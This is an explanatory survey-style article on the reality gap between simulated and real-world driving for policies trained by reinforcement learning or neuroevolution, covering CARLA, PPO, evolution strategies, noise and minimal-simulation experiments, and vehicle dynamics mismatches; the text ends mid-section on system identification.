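# The reality gap for driving policies trained in simulation by reinforcement learning or evolution

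## Training a driving policy in simulation and what the reality gap is

A driving policy is a function, today nearly always a neural network, that turns what a car observes into commands such as steering, throttle and brake. Developers often train the policy in a simulator before moving it to a real vehicle. The simulator is a program that computes how the car, its sensors and the surrounding traffic respond to each command. Many policies that drive well in the simulator drive worse on the road, and this loss of performance is called the reality gap, or sim-to-real gap.

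People accept this problem because training on real roads is expensive and dangerous. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *CARLA* that running even one robotic car takes significant money and staff, and that one car cannot collect enough of the unusual cases. Some of those cases, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, strengthens the case for simulation because it requires a great deal of driving, much of it bad. Their learner drove for the equivalent of 12 days without a break, a small amount by the standards of the method, and still hit a stationary object about every 0.4 km in the town where it had trained. Simulation is also repeatable and fast. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, according to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues,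 2026).

The 2017 paper introduced CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving that has since become the standard one in research. It runs on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. A server program computes the physics and draws the scene, and a client program sends it driving commands and receives sensor readings. The first version had two small towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road, and offered only cameras and perfect images of depth and object class. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers about 100 papers that use CARLA, also lists lidar (laser ranging), radar, GPS and inertial sensors. CARLA can also give a policy the exact position and outline of every vehicle and pedestrian. This is called privileged information because a real sensor cannot provide it.

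According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Bench2Drive is now the default simulator test for networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. It consists of 220 CARLA routes, each with one difficult situation. *LaWanle* (2026) excludes CARLA benchmarks from its comparison, arguing that game-engine images and a small number of scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator.

### The training loop

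Training runs in steps, often ten or twenty per simulated second. At each step, the policy receives an observation, such as a camera image and the current speed, and outputs an action. The simulator applies the action and advances the world by one step. A formula called the reward function then scores the step, and the policy receives its next observation. The drive ends when the car reaches its goal, crashes or runs out of time. The sum of the rewards over the drive is the return, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network over millions of steps to make the return as large as possible.

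In the 2017 experiment, the reward was a weighted sum of five terms. Speed and progress towards the goal raised it, while collision damage and overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane lowered it. Evolutionary learning uses a coarser score, a fitness function that evaluates a whole drive or policy. It keeps the best policies in a population and varies them.

Imitation learning needs neither score. The developer records human drivers and trains the network to reproduce their actions, minimising the average difference between its output and the driver's over a fixed set of recorded moments. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected return over drives that the policy itself produces, good and bad. Imitation therefore requires no crashes and can start with data from real roads, but those data contain little about the consequences of the policy's own mistakes. Reinforcement learning provides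 that information, but it needs a safe place to make the mistakes and someone to write the reward. Imitation is the dominant method in practice, according to *DriveMLP* (2026). *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine the two, in which imitation gives the network basic competence and a second stage, which can use reinforcement learning, refines it.

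Reinforcement learning is closed-loop training, meaning that the policy's actions change what happens next. An open-loop test compares the policy's output with a recording, so the output has no effect on what happens next. The two kinds of test can rank the same systems differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven driving systems and compared each system's open-loop error, the distance between planned and recorded paths, with its closed-loop driving score in CARLA. The rank correlation was −0.36, which is not distinguishable from chance with only seven systems, and the system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score that counts collisions, road departures and progress did far better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems, though it still put 3 of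 the 28 possible pairs in the wrong order and eight is a small sample.

### The gap as a difference in expected return

The standard notation for this loop is the partially observed Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observed" means that the policy never receives the full state. For driving, the parts are these:

- the states s: the position and speed of the ego vehicle (the one that the policy drives) and of everyone else, the road, the signals, the grip of the tyres;
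- the actions a: steering, throttle and brake, or a desired path and speed;
- the transition function T(s′ | s, a): the probability of each next state, given the present state and action;
- the observation model O(o | s): what the sensors report in a given state;
- the reward function R(s, a);
- the discount factor γ, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected discounted return of the policy π,

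J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over the drives that the policy produces. With γ equal to 1 the bracket is simply the return. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, who trained a policy in CARLA and ran it on a full-size electric van, set γ to 0.98 with 20 steps a second. A penalty 2.5 seconds ahead then weighs about 36 percent of the same penalty now.

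The simulator is one such process and the road is another. The reality gap of a policy is the difference between its expected returns in the two:

G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_road(π).

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap in the same way but allows any performance measure in place of J, provided that it is applied identically in simulation and in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute value of the difference the "performance gap" and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments.

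The distinction between the mismatch and G matters whichever name is used, because the size of the mismatch does not determine the size of G. A policy that tolerates the differences can transfer well even from a crude simulator. But training rewards any behaviour that raises the return, which can include behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. This is called simulator exploitation, and it can produce a large gap from a small modelling error.

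J_road is hard to measure because a reward function like CARLA's uses exact lane overlaps, which a car on the street can only estimate. Testers usually use success rates or interventions by a safety driver instead. Measuring the gap also requires similar drives in simulation and on the road. Huang and colleagues report success on 27 percent of simulated routes and in 75 to 90 percent of trials with the van, but the van trials were slow, isolated manoeuvres, and they warn that the two are not comparable in difficulty. Subtracting the van's success rate from the simulated one would therefore give a meaningless negative gap.

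### Four sources of the gap

Da and colleagues sort the causes by the parts of the decision process: observations, actions, transitions and reward.

Simulated observations tend to be complete and clean. Huang and colleagues first trained their policy on a bird's-eye view, a top-down map in which CARLA marked the road and all surrounding traffic without error. On the van, software had to rebuild that map from a single forward camera, which covered roughly 20 metres ahead and nothing behind.

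Actions differ because most simulators execute a command instantly and exactly, while real steering and brakes respond late and imprecisely. Some simulators also restrict the policy to a few coarse commands, although a real car accepts a continuous range.

A transition mismatch means that the same state and action lead to different next states in simulation and in reality. Part of the mismatch comes from physics. CARLA's default car has a wheelbase of 2.875 m, while the van's was 3.67 m. With the front wheels turned 10 degrees, the simulated car follows a circle of 16 m radius and the van one of 21 m, using the common simplification that treats a car as a bicycle. The other part comes from how people behave. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that simulators typically reduce humans to simplified agents with preset motions and basic reactions, so a policy may come to rely on drivers who always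 brake for it. The distinction between action and transition mismatches is partly a matter of convention. Huang and colleagues, for example, count actuator delay and wheelbase together as one "dynamics gap".

The reward function can contribute to the reality gap through training, even though a finished policy usually runs on the road without a reward. Designers write the function for the simulator, so it can omit situations that occur only in the real world. For example, if the simulator has no ambulances, designers have no reason to add a term for yielding to them.

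### Failures that are not a reality gap

A policy can also fail on the road for reasons unrelated to the simulator's accuracy, most commonly because the streets are unfamiliar. In a test run entirely in simulation, Dosovitskiy and colleagues moved three systems from the training town to CARLA's second town. Success in traffic fell from 83 to 38 percent for the imitation learner, from 77 to 24 percent for a modular pipeline of separate perception, planning and control, and from 7 to 2 percent for the reinforcement learner. They attributed the drop to training in a single town, with one set of textures and 3D models. A later policy by Huang and colleagues had the same weakness. It succeeded on 57 percent of routes in its training town, before any adaptation for the van, and on at most 10 percent in four other towns.

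Huang and colleagues distinguish a "task-and-geometry gap" from the "sensing-and-dynamics" gap, although they class both as sim-to-real. The distinction is useful because researchers can check for the first gap before any road test, by driving the policy in an unseen simulated town. If the policy performs worse there, it has failed to generalise. Training on more varied roads might fix this, but better tyre physics or camera models will not.

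A reward function that is wrong both in simulation and on real streets is a separate problem from the reality gap. The 2017 reward function had no term for red lights, although CARLA has traffic lights, and the tests allowed every system to ignore them. If a policy trained with that function drove on a real street exactly as it did in CARLA, G would be zero, but the car would still run red lights.

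### Why small errors compound

Even a small mismatch can take a car out of its lane within seconds. Suppose a car with CARLA's default wheelbase of 2.875 m is driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) down the middle of a straight lane, and its front wheels point half a degree to one side of the angle the policy commands. The car then follows a curve with a curvature κ of tan(0.5°)/2.875, or about 0.003 per metre. Its sideways offset after t seconds is roughly v²t²κ/2, the same form that Huang and colleagues use to bound the effect of steering errors. The offset is 15 cm after one second and 61 cm after two. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after 2.4 seconds, 24 m down the road. An open-loop test would register the same half-degree error at every frame but would not show the car leaving its lane.

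A competent policy corrects its position. If it steers back by one degree for each metre of offset, and also straightens the car, the car settles half a metre off centre. The car leaves the drivable area when the policy responds badly to the off-centre view, which is likely if its training contained few such views. Yang and colleagues use this case, in which a slight lane-centring deviation accumulates, to explain why imitation alone is not enough.

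Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give a classic bound on this effect for imitation in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving, because each mistake may lead to situations the expert never demonstrated. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to new situations. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, has the expert label the situations it gets into, and retrains it on all the data collected so far.

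Steering errors can be worse than this bound suggests, because the bound assumes that the learner can match the expert's choices exactly most of the time, which is unrealistic for continuous quantities. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which every smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from demonstrations makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps disturbances. These problems are worst cases, and sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid this exponential growth. In the paper's simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time also performed much better.

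A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator makes its own mistakes and practises recovering from them, which addresses the cause of an imitator's compounding errors. But it practises with simulated steering, tyres and traffic. If any of these differ from the real ones, the car can end up in situations that the policy never encountered in training, where its errors can compound as an imitator's do.

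## Choosing the learning method: reinforcement learning or evolution

Reinforcement learning and evolution can both train a policy on the mistakes it makes in a simulator. Both send commands to the simulator and collect scores, without using its equations. They differ in how often they need a score and in what they change in response. Reinforcement learning is now the usual choice for driving policies, but much of the early experimental work on the reality gap used evolution, on robots small enough to fit on a desk.

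### One generation of neuroevolution

Neuroevolution is evolutionary learning with a population of neural networks. Milvydas (2025), in *Autonomous Car Driving using Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Algorithm*, evolved populations of 30 networks in the racing simulator TORCS. One generation runs roughly like this:

1. Each network drives once in the simulator, and its weights stay fixed for the whole drive.
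2. The fitness function gives each drive one number. Milvydas added up the car's speed along the track and reduced the score when the car left the track or hit a wall.
3. The program ranks the networks by fitness and removes the worst.
4. It fills the gaps with new networks, by combining pairs of good ones (crossover) and making small random changes (mutation).

Eighty-three such generations took about 2,500 drives. The mix of survivors and newcomers varies between experiments. Elmenreich and Klingler (2007) worked with 100 networks in *Genetic Evolution of a Neural Network*. In their standard setting, they kept the best 15 and another 12 chosen partly by chance, then added 48 offspring, 20 mutants and 5 entirely new networks.

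Milvydas used NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves the network's wiring as well as its weights. *Evolving a Real-World Vehicle Warning System* (Kohl, Stanley and colleagues, 2006) describes the method. NEAT starts with networks that connect inputs directly to outputs, and mutations occasionally add a connection or a neuron. Networks with different structures are hard to combine, so NEAT numbers every new connection. Offspring inherit the numbers, and crossover lines up the connections whose numbers match. NEAT also groups similar networks into species and makes the members of a species share their fitness. A network with a new structure then competes mainly with similar networks, which gives its weights time to improve.

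Evolution strategies are another branch of the family. The version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tested does not combine pairs of networks. Instead, the program keeps one network with weights θ. In each generation it makes n copies, adds a random vector σzᵢ to the weights of copy i, runs one drive with each copy and records the scores Fᵢ. It then updates the weights:

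θ ← θ + (α / nσ) · (F₁z₁ + F₂z₂ + … + Fₙzₙ),

where σ sets the size of the random changes and α the size of the step. The weights move towards the changes that came with high scores. The sum is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the average score rises fastest, and the program obtains it without differentiating anything.

### One policy-gradient update

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the method known as PPO. Delavari and colleagues call it the dominant algorithm in driving research among those that learn no model of the environment, and credit its stability and simplicity. It is a policy-gradient method: the policy gives a probability for each possible action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. One update has four steps:

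1. Several copies of the simulator run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The program records each observation, action and reward, and the probability that the policy gave to the action.
2. A second network, the value function V, estimates the return still to come from each state. The program uses it to compute the advantage Aₜ of each action, a measure of how much better things went than V predicted.
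3. The program adjusts the policy's weights by gradient ascent, usually in several passes over the data.
4. It also trains V on the observed returns, then discards the data and starts again with the new policy.

The simplest advantage estimate is Aₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and PPO implementations usually add later differences of the same kind with shrinking weights. The third step maximises the average over all recorded steps of

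min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ),

where ρₜ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The clip function holds ρₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Suppose the policy brakes behind a slowing car with probability 0.20, and the value estimate V for this situation is 10. After the policy brakes, the reward is 1 and V for the next situation is 12. With γ = 0.98, the advantage is 1 + 11.76 − 10 = 2.76, so the update makes braking more likely. With ε = 0.2, the formula stops rising once the probability passes 0.24. If the advantage were negative, it would stop rising once the probability fell below 0.16. Because the formula takes a minimum, the limit does not apply when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so later passes can still undo a harmful change.

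Without the limit, repeated passes over the same data can ruin the policy. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version without a limit averaged −0.39, and the version with a limit of ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82.

### What each method needs

| | PPO | Neuroevolution |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A reward at every step | One fitness value per drive |
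| Derivatives | Of the policy and value networks | None |
| Source of random variation | The actions | The weights, and in NEAT the wiring |
| Late consequences of an action | Discounted | Counted in full |

PPO gets more information from each simulated drive than evolution does. Eight simulators that each run 1,000 steps give PPO 8,000 scored actions for one update. Thirty evolving networks that each drive 1,000 steps use 30,000 steps and produce only 30 scores. Salimans and colleagues found that evolution needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C, an older policy-gradient method, on most Atari games. If that ratio held for driving, the 12 days of practice in the first CARLA experiment would become 36 to 120 days.

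Evolution partly offsets this by needing less computation. Salimans and colleagues report a roughly threefold reduction, because their method has no value function and computes no derivatives. The work also spreads easily over many processors, which need to exchange only one number per drive. Using 1,440 processors, the team took under ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk. That was strikingly fast in 2017, but simulators that run thousands of robots at once now speed up both methods.

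Evolution has the strongest case in tasks where actions have effects much later. The noise in a policy-gradient estimate grows with the number of steps in the drive, while the noise in an evolution-strategy estimate does not. Discounting reduces this problem but makes the learner give little weight to distant consequences. Huang and colleagues' van experiment used γ = 0.98 and 20 steps a second. With those settings, a penalty 30 seconds ahead counts for about five millionths as much as an immediate one. A policy that picks the wrong lane half a minute before a junction therefore gets almost no direct signal from the missed turn. A fitness score for the whole drive includes the full penalty, although the score alone does not identify the lane choice as the cause.

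Researchers disagree about how much harder evolution is to use with large networks. Elmenreich and Klingler suspected that a genetic algorithm might fail on a network of 200 neurons. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the task matters more than the number of weights, since duplicating every input of a simple model doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder.

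### How both methods exploit simulator errors

Neither method has information about which of the simulator's responses are physically right. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) note that most engineers, by contrast, know the limits of their simulation tools and avoid relying on what the tools get wrong. In PPO, if a random action triggers a simulator error and the reward exceeds the prediction of the value function V, the update makes that action more likely. In evolution, a mutated network that triggers the error ranks high and leaves more offspring.

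*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes of this kind from researchers who evolved robots and virtual creatures. One simulator saved computation by using coarser time steps for creatures with fewer cells, and evolution found cases that the simulator's physics handled badly. The researchers often didn't know about such bugs until a strange solution got a high score.

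A single score per drive makes such an exploit harder to trace. Suppose a simulator gives tyres too much grip on kerbs, and a policy learns to cut one corner at a speed that would spin a real car. A lap of 600 steps that used to score 800 points now scores 824. A PPO run produces 600 separate rewards for that lap, and the extra 24 points are in the dozen or so steps around the corner. The evolutionary algorithm receives only the total, and the increase could equally have come from later braking or a smoother line. The developer has to replay the drive, and perhaps the drives of the network's ancestors, to find the cause. Anyone who evolves a driving policy should log the parts of the fitness function step by step, but the algorithm doesn't need this log to run, so it is easy to leave out.

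### The 1995 noise experiment

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how the amount of random noise in a simulator affects transfer. Their robot was the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors that can detect nearby objects and measure light. They built the simulator from measurements of the real robot's motors and sensors.

They evolved controllers for two tasks. In obstacle avoidance, the robot had to cover ground in a 50 cm square arena with four cardboard cylinders. The fitness function was V(1 − √D), where V was the total wheel speed and D the net difference between the two wheels, so the best strategy was to drive fast and turn left about as much as right. In light seeking, the robot had to approach a 60-watt lamp from the far end of a larger arena, and its fitness fell as the sum of its squared distances from the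 lamp grew.

The simulator had no noise, noise of the size observed on the real robot, or double that. Five runs for each combination of task and noise level made thirty runs. Each run began with 64 random networks and made 1,000 fitness evaluations, each the average of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. The researchers then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot. They gave each controller one mark out of ten for the quality of its simulated behaviour and another for how closely its real behaviour matched. The averages were:

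| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: sim-to-real match | Light: quality | Light: sim-to-real match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As observed | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Observed noise gave the best match in both tasks. None of its ten controllers scored below 6 for the match, while six of the other twenty did. The order of the other two noise levels is less certain, because their averages differ by at most 0.6 points and each covers only five runs. The scores were also subjective, because the researchers assigned them by eye. They wrote that it was unclear what an objective scoring system would look like.

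Two of the failures explain the pattern better than the averages do. One obstacle avoider, evolved without noise, always turned exactly ninety degrees. In the simulator, this took it round the room indefinitely with a good score. The real robot never turned exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and hit obstacles on the side where its network could not detect them.

The other failure came from too much noise. A light seeker evolved with double noise used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive both wheels forward at once. In the simulator, the excess noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold together, and the robot advanced. The real robot had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed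 into the rear wall. The controller scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation but 2 for how closely the real behaviour matched it.

Jakobi and colleagues quote a prediction that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made three years before their experiment. Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs which work well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones, because real sensing and movement are so hard to simulate. The Khepera results contradict this prediction for one simple robot. Even the failed controllers behaved somewhat as they had in simulation, and the best light seeker's behaviour was indistinguishable from its simulation. But Jakobi and colleagues thought that Brooks probably had different machines in mind, and that the Khepera was far easier to simulate than many robots. They expected their approach to become less feasible as the interaction between robot and surroundings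 grew more complex. That interaction is much more complex for a car at speed, with sliding tyres and other drivers around it, than for a Khepera.

### Minimal simulations

The jittering light seeker is a warning to anyone who hopes to cover up a simulator's errors with extra noise. Noise that is present in every trial is a dependable feature of the simulator, and evolution can use it like any other. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed to change the simulator between trials instead. The method has three steps:

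1. Choose a few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, and model them.
2. Vary everything else in the simulator at random from one trial to the next, so widely that a controller which relies on it cannot score well every time.
3. Vary the chosen interactions as well, by smaller amounts, so that a controller has to tolerate errors in the model.

The result is a minimal simulation, which can be crude and therefore fast. Jakobi tested the idea on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot passed a light on one side of a corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and had no junction. Instead, the simulated robot drove down one straight corridor, and the program then moved it into the middle of a second one, facing the wall.

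This made the model wrong at junctions, where a real robot has an opening behind it but the simulated robot had a solid wall. Jakobi therefore made the sensors return high, low or random values for that stretch of wall, depending on the trial, so a controller had to ignore those readings to score well consistently. He also varied the corridor width, the starting angle, the response of the infrared sensors and a steady error in the wheel speeds from trial to trial.

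A typical run took about four hours and covered more than 17 months of simulated driving. Jakobi then tested one evolved network on the real robot, and it succeeded in all 60 trials. One of the three real corridors was 11 cm wide, narrower than the 13 to 23 cm corridors used in training.

Jakobi now judged success by whether the real robot performed the task reliably, rather than by whether it behaved as it had in the simulator, which had been the standard in 1995. The new standard is more useful for a driving policy, but the method has drawbacks. If the simulation varies too much, no successful controller evolves. The designer must also know which interactions the task needs, and city driving needs many, including other people's reactions. Domain randomisation, now common in reinforcement learning, is a later form of the same idea.

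### Scoring transfer alongside fitness

Mouret and colleagues tried to steer evolution away from gaits that exploited the simulator's errors, instead of correcting those errors. Their robot had four legs and eight motors, and two numbers determined its gait. Fitness was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits from ordinary evolution moved the robot an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm in reality. The simulator modelled foot slippage badly, and evolution had favoured gaits that depended on it.

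With only two numbers to vary, the team could map fitness across their range by running 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four peaks of high fitness, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. Many gaits nevertheless worked well in both. The simulator was accurate for part of the range, but the evolutionary algorithm was given no information about which part.

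Their transferability approach supplies this information as a second objective. For each candidate x, the algorithm tries to

maximise both fitness(x) and estimated transferability(x),

where transferability measures how closely the real movement would follow the simulated one. The estimate starts from a few trials on the real robot. Every 20 generations, the researchers test the candidate that differs most from the rest and add the result. For untested candidates, the program interpolates from three features of the simulated behaviour: distance covered, average body height and final heading. The two objectives often conflict, so at the end the developer sets a minimum transferability and takes the fittest candidate above it.

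With about ten real trials per run, the method found gaits that performed almost equally in simulation and reality. On the real robot, these gaits also covered more ground than those found by the alternative methods, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 trials. The gaits still fell short of the best possible one, which covered about 1,500 mm.

The method searches for a high simulated return among policies whose reality gap G(π) is probably small. This would suit driving, where a slightly slower policy that transfers is more useful than a fast one that does not. But it requires testing unfinished policies in the real world, including some that the simulator probably models inaccurately. A desktop robot can fall over without harm, whereas a car would need a closed track and a safety driver. Ten trials are also unlikely to cover the range of situations that a driving policy meets.

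### Evolved driving controllers

Early work on evolution for cars trained networks to warn a human driver rather than to drive. Kohl and colleagues used NEAT to evolve networks that predicted how soon a car would crash. They recorded a person driving among six other cars in a racing simulator, then scored each network by its mean squared error against the recorded crashes. Networks with simulated laser sensors had an error of 0.028, and networks that received a camera image of 20 by 14 pixels had an error of 0.043. The best of three fixed rules (always, never or randomly warn) had an error of 0.074.

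The camera-based network probably exploited the simulator. Kohl and colleagues blacked out the pixels one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Some were at the very top of the image, where the simulated sky almost always had the same colour, and the network may have used them as a constant reference that a real sky would not provide. The team then evolved new networks on recordings from a wheeled robot among obstacles, but showed results only on the training data. These results are evidence that NEAT can fit real sensor data, but they do not test transfer from the simulator. The team left work on a full-size vehicle for the future.

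Elmenreich and Klingler evolved a steering and speed controller for a model car with three infrared distance sensors. Unlike the Khepera, the car could not turn on the spot, and its turning radius was 0.82 m. The fitness function measured how far the car got from its starting point. After 200 generations, the best network scored 356, against 160 for a conventional hand-written navigation system. Both scores come from the simulator, and Elmenreich and Klingler wrote that the controller would need further generations on the real car.

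Recent studies have also used only simulation. *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies* (2025) reports that NEAT cut the average lap time from 58.3 to 42.5 seconds for one starting point.

 The fastest controllers in the Xpilot-AI study approached corners from the outside, cut to the inside and ran wide again, as racing drivers do.

Milvydas compared reinforcement learning with evolution, giving each method 2,500 drives in TORCS and the same scoring formula. The reinforcement learner was DDPG, a method for continuous actions that reuses stored experience, and the evolutionary method was NEAT. A hybrid used NEAT for the first 900 drives and then trained the evolved network with DDPG. On the training track, NEAT's network took 2 min 12 s for a lap, DDPG's 1 min 47 s and the hybrid's 1 min 43 s. NEAT was also the slowest of the three on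 two unseen tracks. However, it was the only one to finish the most demanding unseen track, where even the simulator's hand-written driver failed.

Network size alone does not seem to explain this. NEAT's network had almost no hidden neurons and DDPG's had 450, but the hybrid's had only five and also failed to finish. NEAT's slower driving may have left it more room for error. The evidence is thin, because Milvydas tested each method for only one lap per track. *NEAT-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* (Shrestha and Bhattarai, 2025) reports that NEAT's success rates on a simulated rover were within a few percentage points of a reinforcement learning baseline's.

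None of these studies put an evolved policy in control of a full-size car, and published cases are very rare, if any exist. There are at least some for reinforcement learning, such as Huang and colleagues' van. Hardly anyone has tried evolution, so this does not prove that evolved policies transfer worse. But a developer who chooses evolution for a road vehicle has little experience to draw on and will probably need more simulated driving. PPO is the safer default unless the task has a natural score only at the end of a drive, or the policy is small enough that the extra drives add little computing time.

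### Where evolution is used now

Evolution is now more promising for setting up a policy's training than for training the policy directly. *Hyperparameter and Neural Architecture Search via Evolutionary Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to choose the network's layers and PPO's settings for simulated cars on a three-lane oval, while PPO trains the policy. Evolution can also search for reward functions, which a reinforcement learner then uses.

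Evolution can also search for scenarios in which a finished policy fails. The policy stays fixed, and the population consists of traffic situations, each described by a few numbers such as the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed and the moment it brakes. The program runs the policy through every situation and gives the highest fitness to those that bring the ego vehicle closest to a collision. It then combines and mutates these situations, and near misses develop into crashes over the generations. Evolution suits this task well because there are few numbers to vary and one score per drive is enough.

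If the fitness function rewards only collisions, the search will produce crashes that no driver could avoid, such as a car that swerves into the ego vehicle from half a metre away. Developers can restrict the other vehicles to plausible movements, or count only crashes that a reference driver avoids. The search can also exploit simulator errors, for example by finding an angle at which the simulated lidar misses a pedestrian that a real lidar would detect. An engineer can discard this kind of false alarm after replaying the scenario. It leads to a fault in the policy only if the developer retrains on the scenario without checking it.

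## Matching the simulated vehicle and sensors to the real ones

PPO and evolution both train a policy on whatever responses the simulator gives. The simulated car therefore has to respond to commands much as the real one does, and real sensors have to be able to supply the policy's inputs. Developers can make the simulator more accurate, and can also choose the policy's inputs and outputs so that the remaining errors matter less.

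### The bicycle model

The kinematic bicycle model is a common way to simulate a car's motion. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slips sideways. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy on a version that makes these updates at every time step Δt:

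- position: x ← x + Δt · v cos θ and y ← y + Δt · v sin θ;
- heading: θ ← θ + Δt · (v / L) tan δ;
- speed: v ← v + Δt · a;
- steering angle: δ ← δ + Δt · ω.

L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The policy chooses the acceleration a and the steering rate ω. Dividing the change of heading by the distance covered gives the curvature of the path:

κ = tan δ / L.

The turning radius is 1/κ. With the front wheels at 10 degrees, tan δ is 0.176, so the radius is 16.3 m for CARLA's default car (L = 2.875 m) and 20.8 m for Huang and colleagues' van (L = 3.67 m). In a right-angle turn, the van ends up 4.5 m wide of the simulated path, more than the width of a lane. The van would have to steer at 12.7 degrees to follow the simulated path.

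Differences in steering range can matter even more, because many policies output steering as a fraction of the maximum angle. Huang and colleagues give that maximum as 70 degrees for CARLA's car and 38.5 degrees for the van. To steer 10 degrees in CARLA, a policy outputs one seventh of the maximum. The same output turns the van's wheels only 5.5 degrees, which increases the turning radius to 38 m.

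| Difference in the real vehicle | Effect on the road |
|---|---|
| Longer wheelbase | It runs wide in bends |
| Different steering ratio or range | Every steering command turns it too much or too little |
| Less tyre grip | It slides in fast bends and takes longer to stop |
| More mass | It speeds up and slows down less for the same pedal command |
| Longer actuator delay | It turns in late and weaves on straight roads |

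A policy can exploit the simulator's no-slip assumption. On the circle of 16.3 m radius at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²κ, or 24.5 m/s², where κ is the curvature. This is two and a half times gravity and far more than ordinary tyres can provide, but the bicycle model follows the circle anyway. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, capped sideways acceleration in the simulator at 3 m/s² and penalised the policy above 1.25 m/s².

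### Delay and weaving

At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 m in 0.1 s, so a steering delay of that length makes it start every turn 1.4 m late. On a straight road, steering delay causes weaving. If a car is moving sideways towards the lane centre at 0.5 m/s and the policy straightens it when it gets there, a delay of 0.14 s lets it go 7 cm past the centre before the steering responds. The policy then steers back, late again, and if its corrections are strong, each swing is larger than the one before.

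Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting in the Future*, measured average delays of 140 ms for steering and 280 ms for engine torque on a production Mercedes-AMG sports car. They were building a conventional controller for drifting, which leaves less room for error than lane keeping. In an idealised simulation, oscillations grew with the delay and became catastrophic above 95 ms. To compensate, they added a predictor that uses the commands already sent to compute the car's state 170 ms ahead and passes it to the controller.

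With a learned policy, the developer can instead include the delay in training by queuing each command before the simulated car executes it. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes this for a vehicle with a hydraulic driveline. The team timed the vehicle's responses to commands and found throttle delays of 0.2 to 0.7 s. A policy trained this way also needs its own recent commands as input, because the car's next movements depend on the commands still in the queue as well as on what the sensors report. At 20 steps a second, a delay of 0.2 s keeps four commands in the queue.

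In one of the MILER tests, Steinecker and colleagues sent the policy's commands straight to a real vehicle without any compensation, and sometimes saw strong oscillations and late manoeuvres. In one case the vehicle missed the first curve, headed for an obstacle and stopped in front of it. The test exposed the policy to every difference between the bicycle model and the vehicle at once, so it does not isolate the effect of delay.

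### System identification

System identification means adjusting a model's parameters until the simulated car reproduces recorded drives of the real one. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, did this for a one-eighth-scale race car:

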